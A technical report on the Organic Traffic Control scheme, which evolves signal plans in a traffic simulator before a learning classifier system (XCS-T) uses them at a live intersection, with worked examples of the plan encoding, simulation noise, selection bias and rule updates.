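# Testing new control rules in simulation before a self-adaptive system may use them

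## Why a live system cannot learn by free trial and error

A self-adaptive system changes its own structure or behaviour while it runs, in response to what it senses about its surroundings and itself. For example, a web application might switch off its recommendation engine when visitor numbers jump, or a traffic signal might retime itself as traffic builds up. Such systems commonly follow rules that specify which action to take in each situation. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) describes the weakness of writing all the rules in advance. The developer has to foresee every situation the system will meet and estimate what each action will do there, and either guess can be wrong. This has led to interest in systems that keep learning while in use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin,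 Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports that one of the most widely used techniques for this is now reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow.

Learning by trial and error means sometimes trying things that turn out badly. This is harmless in a board game, but in a live system (the working technical system under control) it causes delay, lost data or damage. Researchers in organic computing, a German research programme of the 2000s, therefore proposed that a program should generate new rules only inside a simulator, and that the live system should learn only when to use each tested rule. Traffic signals were one of their main test cases, and the most detailed account is Prothmann's doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Organic Traffic Control* (2011).

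### One intersection and its signal plans

Traffic signals divide time among streams of traffic that would otherwise collide. A signal group is a set of lights that always show the same colour together, and a phase is a period in which certain signal groups have green. The signal runs through its phases in a fixed order, and one full round is a cycle. A stream's green time is the number of seconds of green it receives in each cycle. A signal plan specifies all of this. The usual measure of a plan's quality is the average delay of all vehicles at the intersection. A vehicle's delay is the time it takes to get past the stop line minus the time it would have taken driving unhindered at the permitted speed.

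How well a plan works depends on the traffic. On the Südtangente, an arterial road in Karlsruhe, workday traffic peaks eastward in the morning and westward in the afternoon. The afternoon peak comes earlier on Fridays, and the sharp peaks disappear at weekends. Engineers can handle a pattern like this with a timetable that has one plan for the morning, another for the evening and another for the night.

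A timetable fails on unusual days. Prothmann compares traffic counts on the Südtangente for Sunday 27 June 2010, when Germany played England in the football World Cup, with those for the Sunday before. Traffic fell drastically during the match and was slightly above normal for the rest of the day, as people made their trips earlier or later. Strikes, demonstrations and blocked roads have similar effects, often at short notice. Fixed plans also become outdated as traffic changes over the years, so an engineer has to revise them.

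So there is a case for letting the intersection find its own plans, but the number of possible plans makes this difficult. Suppose a signal has three phases, and 45 seconds of the cycle remain to be divided among them after the minimum greens and changeovers. In whole seconds, there are 1,081 ways to divide that time for a single cycle length. Prothmann puts the number of possible plans in the thousands.

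Trying a plan takes at least one full cycle. With a 70-second cycle, trying each of the 1,081 plans once would take 21 hours, but the traffic conditions they are being tested for may last half an hour. One cycle is also too short to judge a plan, because vehicles arrive at random and a plan can score well by chance. The controller in the thesis therefore runs a plan for a preset number of cycles before scoring it.

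A bad trial also harms drivers and spoils the measurement that follows. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour arrive in one lane, which is nearly 12 per 70-second cycle, and one vehicle can leave every two seconds while the light is green. With 30 seconds of green, up to 15 vehicles get through and the queue clears. With 15 seconds, only seven or eight do, so the queue grows by about four vehicles every cycle. It is still there when the trial ends, so the next plan is tested on a lane that is already backed up.

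### How an ordinary rule learner explores

Every reinforcement learner has to divide its time between exploitation, which means taking the action with the best record so far, and exploration, which means trying an action to learn its effect, at the risk of a bad result. If it never explores, it stays with the first tolerable plan it finds. Exploring freely may eventually lead it to a better plan, but people have to wait in queues while it experiments.

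The organic computing group started from a learning classifier system, which learns by using rewards to update a population of rules, called classifiers. The standard version is XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995. Each XCS rule has an action and a condition that specifies the situations it applies to. It also has a prediction of the reward the action will bring, a running estimate of the prediction's typical error, and a fitness value that reflects how accurate its predictions are relative to those of other rules for the same situations.

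When a situation arises, XCS collects all the rules whose conditions match. For each action these rules propose, it averages their predicted rewards, giving fitter rules more weight. It then takes the action with the highest average if it is exploiting, or a random one if it is exploring. Finally, it uses the reward it receives to correct the rules that proposed the action.

New rules enter the population in two ways. If no rule matches the current situation, XCS creates one with a condition that fits the situation and a randomly chosen action, a step called covering. From time to time, it also creates rules by recombining and mutating copies of the fitter ones. This second method comes from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, make variants of the better ones and carry the best over from one generation to the next. In both cases, XCS evaluates the new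 rule by carrying out its action in the environment and observing the result.

Trial and error was harmless on the problems that researchers used to develop XCS. Wilson tested XCS on artificial animals looking for food in a maze and on evaluating logical functions, where a wrong answer wastes one step of computing time. However, Reichhuber and Tomforde (2022), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, put trial and error first among the drawbacks that keep reinforcement learning out of real-world systems. They also criticise XCS for having no controlled way to explore and for making rules only for situations that have already occurred.

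XCS had controlled traffic signals before, at least in simulation. Prothmann reviews work by Larry Bull and colleagues in which XCS ran an intersection with two phases. It decided only whether to extend or end the current green or, in another version, which of four extensions to choose. Its results were competitive with those of conventional controllers. This is fair evidence that a classifier system can run a signal when it has only a few actions to learn about. The evidence does not carry over to whole signal plans at an intersection with several phases, because classifier systems need more trials as their conditions and actions become more complex.

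### Three remedies and their faults

For traffic signals, Prothmann rejects three remedies: accepting exploration in the live system, moving XCS's exploration into a simulator, and finishing all learning before the system goes into service.

If a program generated signal plans at random and ran them at a real intersection, the great majority would drastically increase delay, because a random division of green time often gives some stream of traffic too little. The learner would also have to run a bad plan several times before recognising it as bad. Researchers commonly give the controller a separate learning period and score it only afterwards. This improves the reported results, but if the learning takes place on a real road, drivers still suffer the delays. Prothmann does, however, accept live exploration where there are few possible actions and a mistake does little harm.

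Running ordinary XCS in a simulator removes the harm, but XCS still searches inefficiently. Covering picks actions at random, and breeding works with the rules already in the population, so when there are thousands of plans to choose from, good ones turn up slowly. This objection is weaker than the one to live exploration, since faster computers shorten the search. But when an unfamiliar traffic situation appears, the intersection still needs a good plan for that particular situation soon. XCS cannot search for one directly, whereas an optimisation algorithm run on exactly that traffic can. The organic computing scheme therefore keeps the simulator and replaces the search method.

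Learning everything at design time is the most attractive of the three options because the live system then never has to experiment. It would work for ordinary weekdays, since a simulator can replay past traffic counts. Prothmann objects that slow drift over the years and days with unforeseen events would take serious effort to cover in advance, and these are the cases for which one wants a learning intersection.

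Much current research nonetheless takes a similar approach, training a signal controller by reinforcement learning in simulation and hoping to transfer it to the road, but the transfer is still a problem. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for this step, lists the ways in which simulators simplify real traffic, from what the sensors register to how vehicles move. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) likewise finds that several challenges remain before such controllers are ready for real use. These concerns are about the simulator's accuracy. Prothmann's concern would hold even if the simulator were perfect, because it cannot help with traffic that nobody thought to simulate.

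The strength of this objection depends on how well a trained controller generalises. A neural network produces an output for any input, even traffic unlike anything in its training, and that output may be decent, whereas a rule base with no matching rule produces nothing. The objection is therefore strongest against rule learners, which are the subject of the thesis. Plans for ordinary weekdays can still be loaded in advance, but the objection shows that learning has to continue afterwards.

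### Where the layered scheme came from

Organic computing took its name from a workshop held in November 2002 by the German Computer Science Society's special interest group on computer architecture. "Organic" refers to lifelike properties, such as adapting to new conditions and recovering from disturbances, not to biological material. The German Research Foundation funded a priority programme on the subject from 2005 to 2011. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, sum up the approach in the motto "Move design-time decisions into runtime!" In their view, an organic system should return to acceptable performance sooner than a conventional one after a disturbance, but it need not perform better in normal operation.

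Two papers in the proceedings of the society's 2006 conference set out the design. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) gave the general form, in which an observer measures what the technical system is doing and a controller intervenes when necessary. *An organic architecture for traffic light controllers* (Rochner, Prothmann and colleagues, 2006) applied the principles of organic computing to a single traffic node, which was to adapt quickly to changing traffic and learn new control strategies by itself where necessary. Hartmut Schmeck's group in Karlsruhe worked with Jürgen Branke, later at Warwick, and with the groups of Christian Müller-Schloer and Jörg Hähner in Hannover, where Fabian Rochner and Sven Tomforde worked. All of them co-wrote the journal version, *Organic traffic light control for urban road networks*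 (Prothmann, Branke and colleagues, 2009).

### One unknown situation, step by step

The controller has two layers on top of the live system. The live layer (Level 1 in the literature) chooses among stored rules in real time and updates their estimates from live results. The search layer (Level 2) creates new rules and tests them in a simulator.

Detectors in the road count the vehicles at each signal group. The controller uses the counts from the last ten cycles to calculate a flow for each group in vehicles per hour, and this list of flows is the situation. Ten cycles is a compromise, because chance fluctuations would dominate an estimate from only two, and a longer window would make the controller slower to detect changes in traffic.

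The list goes to the live layer, which runs XCS-T, Prothmann's version of XCS for traffic signals. Each XCS-T rule has a range of flows for each signal group, and it matches if every measured flow falls within the range for its group. On an ordinary Sunday some rule would match, and XCS-T would run the plan with the lowest predicted delay. This afternoon the road is far emptier than usual for this time of day, so no rule matches.

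When no stored rule matches the current traffic, standard XCS makes up a plan at random and runs it. XCS-T never invents an action in the live system. Instead, it temporarily reuses the plan that the search layer developed for the most similar traffic. It copies that plan's rule and broadens the copy's condition until it covers the current situation, a step this report calls widening. Before running the plan, XCS-T checks that its green times can handle the traffic now arriving. If no stored plan passes this check, XCS-T uses a default plan.

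Meanwhile, the search layer sets up a traffic simulator with the flows just measured and starts an evolution strategy. This evolutionary algorithm mutates and recombines vectors of real numbers, here the cycle length and the phase durations, and keeps the best ones. Most of the early candidates may perform very badly, but they delay only simulated cars.

When the search ends, the search layer passes XCS-T its best plan and the average delay the simulator estimated for it. XCS-T uses these to make a tested rule, which is one whose action has been simulated for the situation that prompted it. The rule's condition is a range of traffic flows around the measured ones, its action is the new plan, and its prediction starts from the simulated delay. By then the match may be over and the traffic back to normal, in which case the rule stays in the population until similar traffic returns. Once the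 rule has been used on the street, the delay measured there begins to correct its prediction.

*Using a Neural Network for Forecasting in an Organic Traffic Control Management System* (Sommer, Tomforde and Hähner) describes the same division of work in a later version of the system. The live layer responds immediately with the best rule it has, while the search layer searches for a better one.

Some live trial and error remains. The widened rule runs a plan in traffic conditions for which nobody tested that plan. A tested rule's first run on the street is also a trial, because the simulated delay may differ from the delay drivers experience. That trial at least starts from an estimate of the result. Prothmann claims only that the scheme removes most of the harm a learner's mistakes would otherwise do.

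## How new rules are evolved and tested in the simulator

When no stored rule matches the current traffic, the search layer uses the measured flows to find a signal plan and estimate its average delay. A search takes minutes, and the traffic can change in the meantime. Sommer's later outline for the same system, *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*, therefore suggests sending the search layer a forecast instead of the measured flows that Prothmann used.

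The simulator, AIMSUN, simulates each vehicle individually. Vehicles enter the road at random intervals, accelerate towards their drivers' preferred speeds, keep their distance from the vehicle ahead and change lanes when the gap is large enough. To test a plan, the search layer loads the flows and the plan into the simulator, runs the traffic for a set period of simulated time and records the average delay. The evolution strategy ranks plans with lower average delays as better.

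### Turning a list of numbers into a signal plan

An evolution strategy makes random changes to its candidates. If it changed the phase durations directly in seconds, the phases would often no longer add up to the cycle, or one of them would fall below its minimum green. Prothmann avoids this with a relative coding that comes from earlier work by Braun. A plan with n phases becomes a list of n + 1 numbers between 0 and 1, its genes. The gene x₀ sets the cycle length:

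cycle = shortest cycle + x₀ × (longest cycle − shortest cycle)

The longest cycle is 120 seconds. The shortest has just enough room for the minimum greens and the transitions between phases. The other genes divide the spare time, which is what remains of the cycle after the transitions and the minimum greens:

phase i = minimum green i + spare time × xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Suppose a signal has three phases with minimum greens of 10, 8 and 8 seconds, and its transitions take 15 seconds. The shortest cycle is then 41 seconds. Let the genes be 0.5 for the cycle and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the phases. The cycle lasts 41 + 0.5 × 79 = 80.5 seconds. Subtracting the 41 seconds of transitions and minimum greens leaves 39.5 seconds to divide among the phases. Phase 1 gets 60% of that, or 23.7 seconds, on top of its minimum of 10, so it lasts 33.7 seconds. By the same calculation, phase 2 lasts 19.85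 seconds and phase 3 lasts 11.95 seconds.

Changing one gene now shifts the whole plan in a sensible way. If x₀ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cycle grows by 7.9 seconds and the phases divide the extra time in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. If x₃ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 instead, the cycle length stays the same, but phase 3 gains 3.2 seconds and the other two phases lose that much between them. Every list of genes decodes to a plan that respects the minimum green times and the maximum cycle length. This matters for safety, and it also means the search never simulates an impossible plan.

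Only the ratios between the phase genes matter, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.15, 0.05) encode the same plan. The search cannot change the order of the phases, because the list does not include it. *EvoSignal* (2026) gives the search more freedom by evolving whole control programs in a traffic simulator.

### How the evolution strategy makes new plans

The search starts from a small population of random plans. This population can also include the best plan the live layer already has, or one calculated with a traffic engineer's formula. For simulated tests, Prothmann recommends eight parents and 24 offspring per generation.

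To make one offspring, the program picks two parents at random, regardless of their delays. For each gene, it copies the value from one parent or the other, again at random. If the parents are (0.5; 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3; 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the offspring might be (0.5; 0.4, 0.3, 0.2).

The program then mutates the offspring by adding a random number to each gene, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each plan carries its own σ, called the step size. Before mutating the genes, the program sets the offspring's step size by multiplying the average of its parents' step sizes by e^z, where z is a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n + 1). For three phases that standard deviation is 0.5, so about two times in three the new step size is between 0.61 and 1.65 times the parents' average. The mutated list might be (0.54; 0.33, 0.32, 0.25), which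 decodes to a cycle of 83.7 seconds with phases of 25.6, 23.2 and 19.9 seconds.

Because the step size is part of the plan, selection acts on it too. Large steps help early on, when the population is far from a good plan. Later they mostly make plans worse, so offspring with smaller steps survive more often, and nobody has to schedule the change in advance.

After simulating all the offspring, the program selects the next parents. In "plus" selection, it picks the best eight plans from the parents and offspring combined. In "comma" selection, it discards the parents and picks the best eight offspring. Plus selection never throws away a good plan, but when tests are noisy, it can also keep a mediocre plan that once had a lucky run. Comma selection discards such a plan after one generation.

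Prothmann compared plus and comma selection on a model of a four-armed intersection in Hamburg with morning peak-hour traffic. Prothmann ran 50 searches for each setting, with at most 400 tests per search, and then simulated the winner of each search ten more times with new random numbers. Plus selection with 8 parents and 24 offspring reached a median delay of 21.36 seconds, while the best comma setting, with 8 parents and 32 offspring, reached 21.45 seconds. When a formula replaced the simulator, which removed the noise, no comma setting beat the best plus settings. Noise therefore reduced the advantage of keeping the parents but did not reverse it.

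### When the search stops and what it returns

The search ends after a fixed number of tests, even if the plans are still improving, because the intersection needs a plan soon. It tests eight random plans and then 16 generations of 24 offspring, for a total of 392 tests. This was still too slow when Prothmann later ran the whole controller with simulated tests, because new requests would have queued up behind the running search. Each search was therefore limited to 12 generations.

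The resulting rule's condition allows each measured flow to vary by 60 vehicles per hour for each lane in the signal group. If the search layer received a flow of 400 vehicles per hour for a single-lane group, the rule covers 340 to 460. The upper limit cannot exceed the flow the plan can handle.

Because the plan has not yet been used on the street, the rule starts with a pessimistic error estimate of 25 seconds for its simulated prediction and a fitness of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

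### How much one simulated test varies

Simulated traffic is random because real traffic is. If 600 vehicles an hour enter a lane, the average gap between them is six seconds. A common way to produce each gap is to pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate −6 × ln(u). A u of 0.5 gives a gap of 4.2 seconds, and a u of 0.05 gives 18 seconds. The simulator also varies the vehicles' properties and their drivers' behaviour. All these random choices are determined by a starting number called the seed. Running a plan twice with the same seed repeats the traffic exactly, while a new seed produces different traffic with the same average flows.

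Prothmann ran one plan with 100 different seeds, simulating two hours each time. In late-morning traffic, the average delay was 19.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.21 seconds between runs. In the morning peak, when traffic exceeded what the plan could handle, the average was 33.3 seconds and the standard deviation 1.58 seconds. Queues explain much of the difference. On a road with spare capacity, a cluster of arrivals delays traffic for only a cycle or two, but on an overloaded road it delays everyone who comes later.

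Longer tests reduce the noise, but halving the random error of an average usually takes about four times as much data, and computing time grows in proportion to simulated time. An hour of light traffic took roughly one second to compute on a single processor core, including about 0.3 seconds to start the simulator.

That start-up time affects whether to run one long test or average several short ones. Prothmann compared four short runs with one long run, both totalling 14,400 simulated seconds. In light traffic, the short runs gave very slightly steadier results, with a standard deviation of 0.146 seconds against 0.156, but took a third more computing time. Shortening them to match the long run's computing time raised their standard deviation to 0.195 seconds. In overloaded traffic, the long run took less computing time and gave steadier results, with a standard deviation of 1.03 seconds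 against 1.60.

The simulated road also starts empty. If it is overloaded, queues are still growing during the test, so the measured delay is too low. Half an hour of unrecorded warm-up traffic largely corrects this. The search skips the warm-up because it did not improve the ranking of plans, which depends only on how their delays compare. An empty start could in principle still distort the new rule's prediction, which depends on the actual level of delay. However, the distortion is small for plans that can handle their traffic, and the search nearly always ends with such plans.

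### Why similar plans are hardest to rank

Survivor selection depends on the order of the plans, so a more useful measure of a test is how often it puts two plans in the wrong order, which random guessing would do half the time. Prothmann built a reference ranking by simulating every plan 100 times for four hours, then counted the pairs that single shorter tests ranked in the opposite order.

One set had 50 random plans, like the population at the start of a search. Another had 15 plans of similar quality from the last generation of a short search. The share of wrong pairs fell below 22.4% within 600 simulated seconds for the random plans, but took at least 4,500 seconds to fall below 22.9% for the similar plans. In both sets, the share fell steeply at first and then levelled off.

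This is because the noise stays about the same size while the real differences shrink. In light traffic, two other plans from the thesis had true average delays of 19.1 and 19.5 seconds, a gap of 0.4. If each plan is run once, with different seeds, the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(0.21² + 0.22²), or 0.30 seconds. If the noise is roughly normal, the worse plan should appear better about 9% of the time. In overloaded traffic the gap was larger, at 1.0 second, but the standard deviation of the difference was 2.0 seconds, which implies an error rate of about 31%. Prothmann measured rates of 9.2% and 29.2%. If the gap in overloaded traffic had been only 0.1 seconds, the calculated error rate would have been 48%, little better than chance.

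Halving the gap between two plans therefore quadruples the simulation needed to tell them apart equally well. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) derives the same relation and points out that it causes the most trouble near the cut-off, where comparisons decide which plans survive. Plans there become nearly equal as the population converges, so a search that has to rank them correctly uses up its budget in a few generations.

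Choosing a plan that is 0.1 seconds worse than another does little harm by itself, since it delays each driver by only 0.1 seconds on average. But a search has to make many small improvements in a row, and it stops making progress when every comparison is close to a coin toss. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) documents such a case in programs that repeatedly revise an AI agent's instructions, and describes each round of noisy selection as a step in an unguided random walk.

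### A formula in place of the simulator

For plans with fixed timings there is a much faster test. In the 1950s Webster worked out a formula for the average delay of a stream of traffic at a signal. One part of it assumes that vehicles arrive evenly spaced. If C is the cycle length, f the fraction of the cycle that is green, M the flow and S the flow that would pass if the light were always green, this part is

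d = C(1 − f)² / (2(1 − M/S)).

Webster then added a term for random arrivals, which he fitted to simulation experiments. In the slightly simplified version that Prothmann uses, the average delay is

D = 0.9 × [d + 1800g² / (M(1 − g))],

where g = M/(fS) is the share of the green time's capacity that the traffic uses. The intersection's average delay is the mean over all streams, weighted by their flows.

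Suppose a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and has 30 seconds of green in a 70-second cycle, during which one vehicle can leave every two seconds. S is then 1,800 vehicles an hour, and the traffic uses 78% of the capacity. The even-arrival part is 17.1 seconds, the random part is 8.2, and the estimated delay is 22.8. With 750 vehicles an hour, the traffic uses 97% of the capacity and the estimate rises to 91 seconds. As g approaches 1, the random term grows without limit, and the formula is known to overestimate delays in this range. The formula does not apply beyond full capacity, so Prothmann set g to 0.99 for overloaded streams.

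The formula misranked 22.4% of the pairs of random plans and 22.9% of the pairs of similar plans. This is odd because the random plans were supposed to be easier to rank. Prothmann attributes the result to the formula's overestimate near full capacity. Many random plans leave some stream close to its limit, and the formula penalises them too heavily. Later generations contain few such plans, and there the formula did as well as a simulation of more than an hour. The figure for similar plans is rough because it rests on only 105 pairs from 15 plans.

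The formula's speed allowed searches of 1,552 tests instead of about 400. Prothmann had listed every feasible plan for the morning peak, and the best had a delay of 25.98 seconds by the formula. With 16 parents and 24 offspring, the search found optimal timings in the vast majority of runs, which suggests that the evolution strategy is sound. It doesn't show that the formula is accurate. Repeating a test averages out random noise but doesn't reduce the formula's error, which is the same each time. The formula also can't be used for signals that respond to individual vehicles, which have to be tested in the simulator.

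### Testing every plan on the same traffic

If two plans are simulated with different traffic, one may get a quiet hour and the other a busy one, so the difference in their delays partly reflects luck. Using the same random seed for both removes much of this noise, because a busy hour then raises both delays and largely cancels out of the difference.

Prothmann measured the effect of common seeds on the two plans whose error rates appear above. In overloaded traffic, they cut wrong rankings from 29.2% to 8%. In light traffic the rate went from 9.2% to 6%, but the 6% comes from only 100 comparisons, too few to establish so small an improvement. In a test with 50 random plans, common seeds helped when runs were short and made no difference when they were long.

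Traffic researchers still compare controllers under identical random seeds. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of signal controllers for the SUMO simulator, recommends doing this with several seeds. *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) ran each of its eight configurations with the same ten seeds. Ten seeds are practical for eight configurations, but a search that has to test hundreds of plans within minutes hardly has time for more than one seed per plan.

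A search that relies on a single seed might find a plan that suits one particular sequence of arrivals and does worse on any other. Prothmann checked for this by retesting with new seeds for every search in the comparisons that follow.

### How to spend a fixed amount of simulation

A search limited to 1,440,000 simulated seconds (400 hours of traffic) can run a few long tests or many short ones, and it can change the test length along the way. Prothmann compared 15 ways of dividing up this time, with 50 searches for each. All the searches used the Hamburg intersection in the morning peak, 8 parents, 24 offspring and one fixed seed. The delays below come from retesting each search's winner with ten new seeds. The upper quartile is the delay that the worst quarter of the searches exceeded.

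| Simulated seconds per test | Same length throughout: median (upper quartile) | Last generation at 10,800 s: median (upper quartile) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 21.71 s (22.46 s) | 21.87 s (22.85 s) |
| 4,500 | 21.33 s (21.94 s) | 21.56 s (22.01 s) |
| 3,600 | 21.36 s (21.86 s) | 21.12 s (21.78 s) |
| 2,700 | 21.57 s (24.40 s) | 21.07 s (21.27 s) |
| 1,800 | 21.96 s (24.82 s) | 21.20 s (21.51 s) |

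When all tests had the same length, an intermediate length worked best. Tests of 5,400 seconds allowed only ten generations, and the search ended too early, while tests of 1,800 seconds allowed 33 generations but ranked the plans poorly.

The best division used 2,700 seconds per test, rising to 10,800 in the last generation. That meant 392 short tests and 32 long ones, since the search retested the eight surviving parents along with the last 24 offspring. Compared with using 2,700 seconds throughout, this left time for four fewer generations but improved the median by half a second and the upper quartile by much more, from 24.40 to 21.27 seconds. Many of the searches that used only short tests seem to have had a good plan in their final population but picked a worse one that had scored well by luck, which long tests at the end mostly prevent.

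Jürgen Branke had argued that evolutionary searches are most sensitive to noise at the beginning and at the end. Prothmann therefore also tried schedules with long tests at both ends, and others in which the test length rose gradually. Their medians ranged from 21.18 to 21.40 seconds. In plus selection the parents stay in the competition, so they must be tested again whenever the test length changes, which leaves less simulation time for testing new plans.

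Retesting only the borderline plans, those ranked around eighth place, did not help either. Retesting two to six of them per generation gave medians between 21.14 and 21.47 seconds. Changing the seed during the search gave medians between 21.04 and 21.24, depending on how often it changed and how the search treated the old scores. The fixed seed reached 21.07, so the worry that it would produce plans tailored to one sequence of arrivals was largely unfounded here.

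Other research supports keeping retests to a minimum. The traffic researcher Kesur found that retesting surviving plans brought no measurable benefit, and that one simulation per plan with common random numbers was best even in overloaded traffic. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) goes further, concluding from a mathematical analysis of simple search algorithms that retesting a parent in every round makes them perform worse, because an unlucky retest can make a good parent look bad and let a worse offspring replace it. Wang and Lu also favour many generations of tests that need little computation when noise is high, though their method adds a few extra tests per generation and gives borderline candidates partial weight. They add that this advice fails when the rankings are already reliable.

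The budget was near the limit of what an intersection could use. On Prothmann's computer, 100 runs with this total length took about five minutes in light traffic and nearly nine in overloaded traffic. Each extra start adds 0.3 seconds, so a search with 424 runs would take roughly seven to ten minutes. Faster processors have since eased this limit, and the tests are easy to run in parallel.

### Why the winning score is too good

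The long tests at the end serve a second purpose, because the winner's score becomes the new rule's prediction. A single plan's simulated delay is as likely to be a little too low as a little too high. But the plan with the lowest delay among many has usually won partly because it is good and partly because its run was lucky, so its score is too low on average.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size when scores and real differences are both normally distributed. On average the winner's score is too good by

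(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and h² is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The factor κ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for sixteen. When the candidates really differ a lot, h² is close to 1 and the winner's lead is mostly real. As they become nearly equal, h² falls towards 0 and the lead becomes mostly luck. This happens as the population in an evolutionary search converges, so the bias is worst when the search picks its final plan.

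Suppose the 32 signal plans in the last generation were all equally good and each was tested with its own seed. For 32 candidates, κ is about 2.1. In light traffic, the delay measured in a 10,800-second test has a standard deviation of somewhat under 0.2 seconds, so the winner's delay would look roughly 0.4 seconds too low. With 2,700-second tests, the error would be about twice that. Real differences between the plans reduce the error, and so does a common seed, because luck shared by all the plans doesn't affect their ranking. Overloaded traffic would increase the error.

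An error of this size from noise is too small to explain the reduction in delay of about 12 seconds that the search achieved. The engineers' morning plan had an average delay of 33.3 seconds in simulated peak traffic at this intersection, while the evolved plans had a median of about 21 seconds when retested with new seeds.

Measured gains can be misleading when real improvements are small compared with the noise. Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. With 16 test questions, the final versions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on questions not used for selection. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the agent experiments of *The Resolution Hypothesis*, recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points shrank to between +0.4 and −3.2 on careful retesting. *Feedback Over Form* (2026),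 which evolved code-writing programs, found that scores dropped by 5–7% when averaged over five runs.

The same bias affects Prothmann's choice of settings. Prothmann compared 15 ways of dividing the budget and used the one with the lowest median as the baseline for the later comparisons of seeds and retests. Its quartiles are identical in all three comparisons, so the same 50 searches were evidently reused each time. The alternatives were therefore compared with a figure selected for being low. Since many of the medians lie within 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of each other, the exact order of the better settings means little. The evidence that long tests in the last generation help is stronger, because the benefit appears at three different test lengths and is large in the upper quartile for the shortest two.

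The prediction for a new rule tends to be slightly optimistic until live results correct it, because the controller in service passes on the winning plan's score from the search itself. The ten-seed retests were done only in the experiments. Running the winning plan once more with a new seed would remove the selection bias. This run would take 10,800 simulated seconds, less than 1% of the budget.

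## How the live system chooses among tested rules and corrects them

Each search adds a tested rule to the live layer. Every few minutes, XCS-T selects a stored plan to run, measures the delay on the street and uses it to correct the prediction.

### Matching rules to the traffic

A rule matches only if the flow of every signal group is within the rule's limits. The Hamburg intersection used in the search experiments has ten signal groups for motor traffic, so a rule does not match if nine of the flows are within its limits but the tenth is not.

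When the search layer delivers a plan for the flows M₁ to Mₙ, XCS-T sets the limits for group i to

lower limit = max(Mᵢ − wᵢ, 0)

upper limit = min(Mᵢ + wᵢ, capacity of group i),

where wᵢ is the tolerance per lane, normally 60 vehicles per hour, times the number of lanes. Prothmann prints "min" in the lower limit as well, which must be a slip. Taken literally, it would put nearly every lower limit at zero, and a plan evolved for the rush hour would match an empty road.

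The lane in the earlier examples, with 30 seconds of green in a 70-second cycle, has a capacity of 771 vehicles an hour. If the search evolved the plan for 740 vehicles an hour, the rule's range runs from 680 to 771 instead of 800, so the rule never matches traffic that would overload its plan.

The ranges of different rules can overlap, so several rules may match the current flows. Together they form the match set.

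### Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted delay

Like XCS, XCS-T weights predictions by fitness. If the matching rules that propose a plan have predictions pⱼ and fitness values Fⱼ, the plan's predicted delay is

(sum of Fⱼ × pⱼ) / (sum of Fⱼ).

The system chooses the plan with the lowest predicted delay, without any randomness, so the same rules and traffic always lead to the same plan. XCS is built to maximise a reward, so the program uses a large constant minus the delay, which does not change the choice.

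*XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) calls this weighted averaging "collective decision making". Ordinary XCS has few actions, and many rules propose each one. XCS-T usually has nothing to average, because each search returns its own combination of phase durations. Two rules normally share a plan only if one is a widened copy of the other. When only one matching rule proposes a plan, the fitness cancels out and the plan's predicted delay is that rule's prediction. A new rule's low initial fitness of 0.01 therefore doesn't stop the system from using its plan immediately if the plan's simulated delay is the lowest in the match set.

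The comparison between overlapping rules slightly favors those created for lighter traffic, because each rule's initial prediction is based on the traffic for which the search created it. For the earlier example of a lane with 30 seconds of green, Webster's formula gives a delay of 19.6 seconds at 540 vehicles an hour and 26.2 seconds at 640. A rule created at 540 covers flows from 480 to 600, and one created at 640 covers 580 to 700. At a flow of 590 both match, and XCS-T picks the rule created at 540, even if the other rule's plan would work better. The harm is probably small, since plans for such similar flows should be similar.

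### Measuring the delay

The chosen plan runs for a waiting period, for which at least two full cycles is recommended. The controller then calculates the intersection's average delay from the delays of the signal groups.

Detectors that count vehicles can't measure a group's delay directly, so the controller has to estimate it by adding up the number of queuing vehicles over time. If an average of four vehicles are queuing during a 70-second cycle, their total delay is 280 seconds. If 12 vehicles pass in that cycle, the average delay is about 23 seconds. Measuring the queue may require extra detectors further up the road, and a traffic model to estimate any part of the queue that extends beyond them.

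For signals with fixed timings, Prothmann suggests applying Webster's formula to the measured flows as a substitute that needs no extra detectors. The result would reflect changes in traffic, but it could not reveal an error in the formula because it would contain the same error.

A real measurement over two cycles, or 140 seconds, is noisy. If noise shrinks with the square root of the measuring time, the standard deviation of 0.21 seconds between two-hour simulations of late-morning traffic becomes about 1.5 seconds for a measurement this short. Any queue left over from the previous plan also worsens the new plan's measured result.

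### Correcting the rule

XCS-T updates every matching rule that proposed the chosen plan. Let D be the measured delay, p the rule's prediction, ε its error estimate and β the learning rate, which is 0.2. The updates are

ε ← ε + β(|D − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(D − p).

Each result therefore moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the measured delay. After n uses, the original simulated value still has a weight of 0.8ⁿ, which is 33% after five uses and 11% after ten. A higher learning rate would correct mistakes sooner but make the prediction follow random fluctuations more closely. At 0.2, noise in the measurements makes the prediction fluctuate with a standard deviation about a third of the noise's own, or half a second in light traffic.

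The fitness update takes two steps. XCS-T first converts the error estimate into an accuracy. With the settings in the thesis, this is

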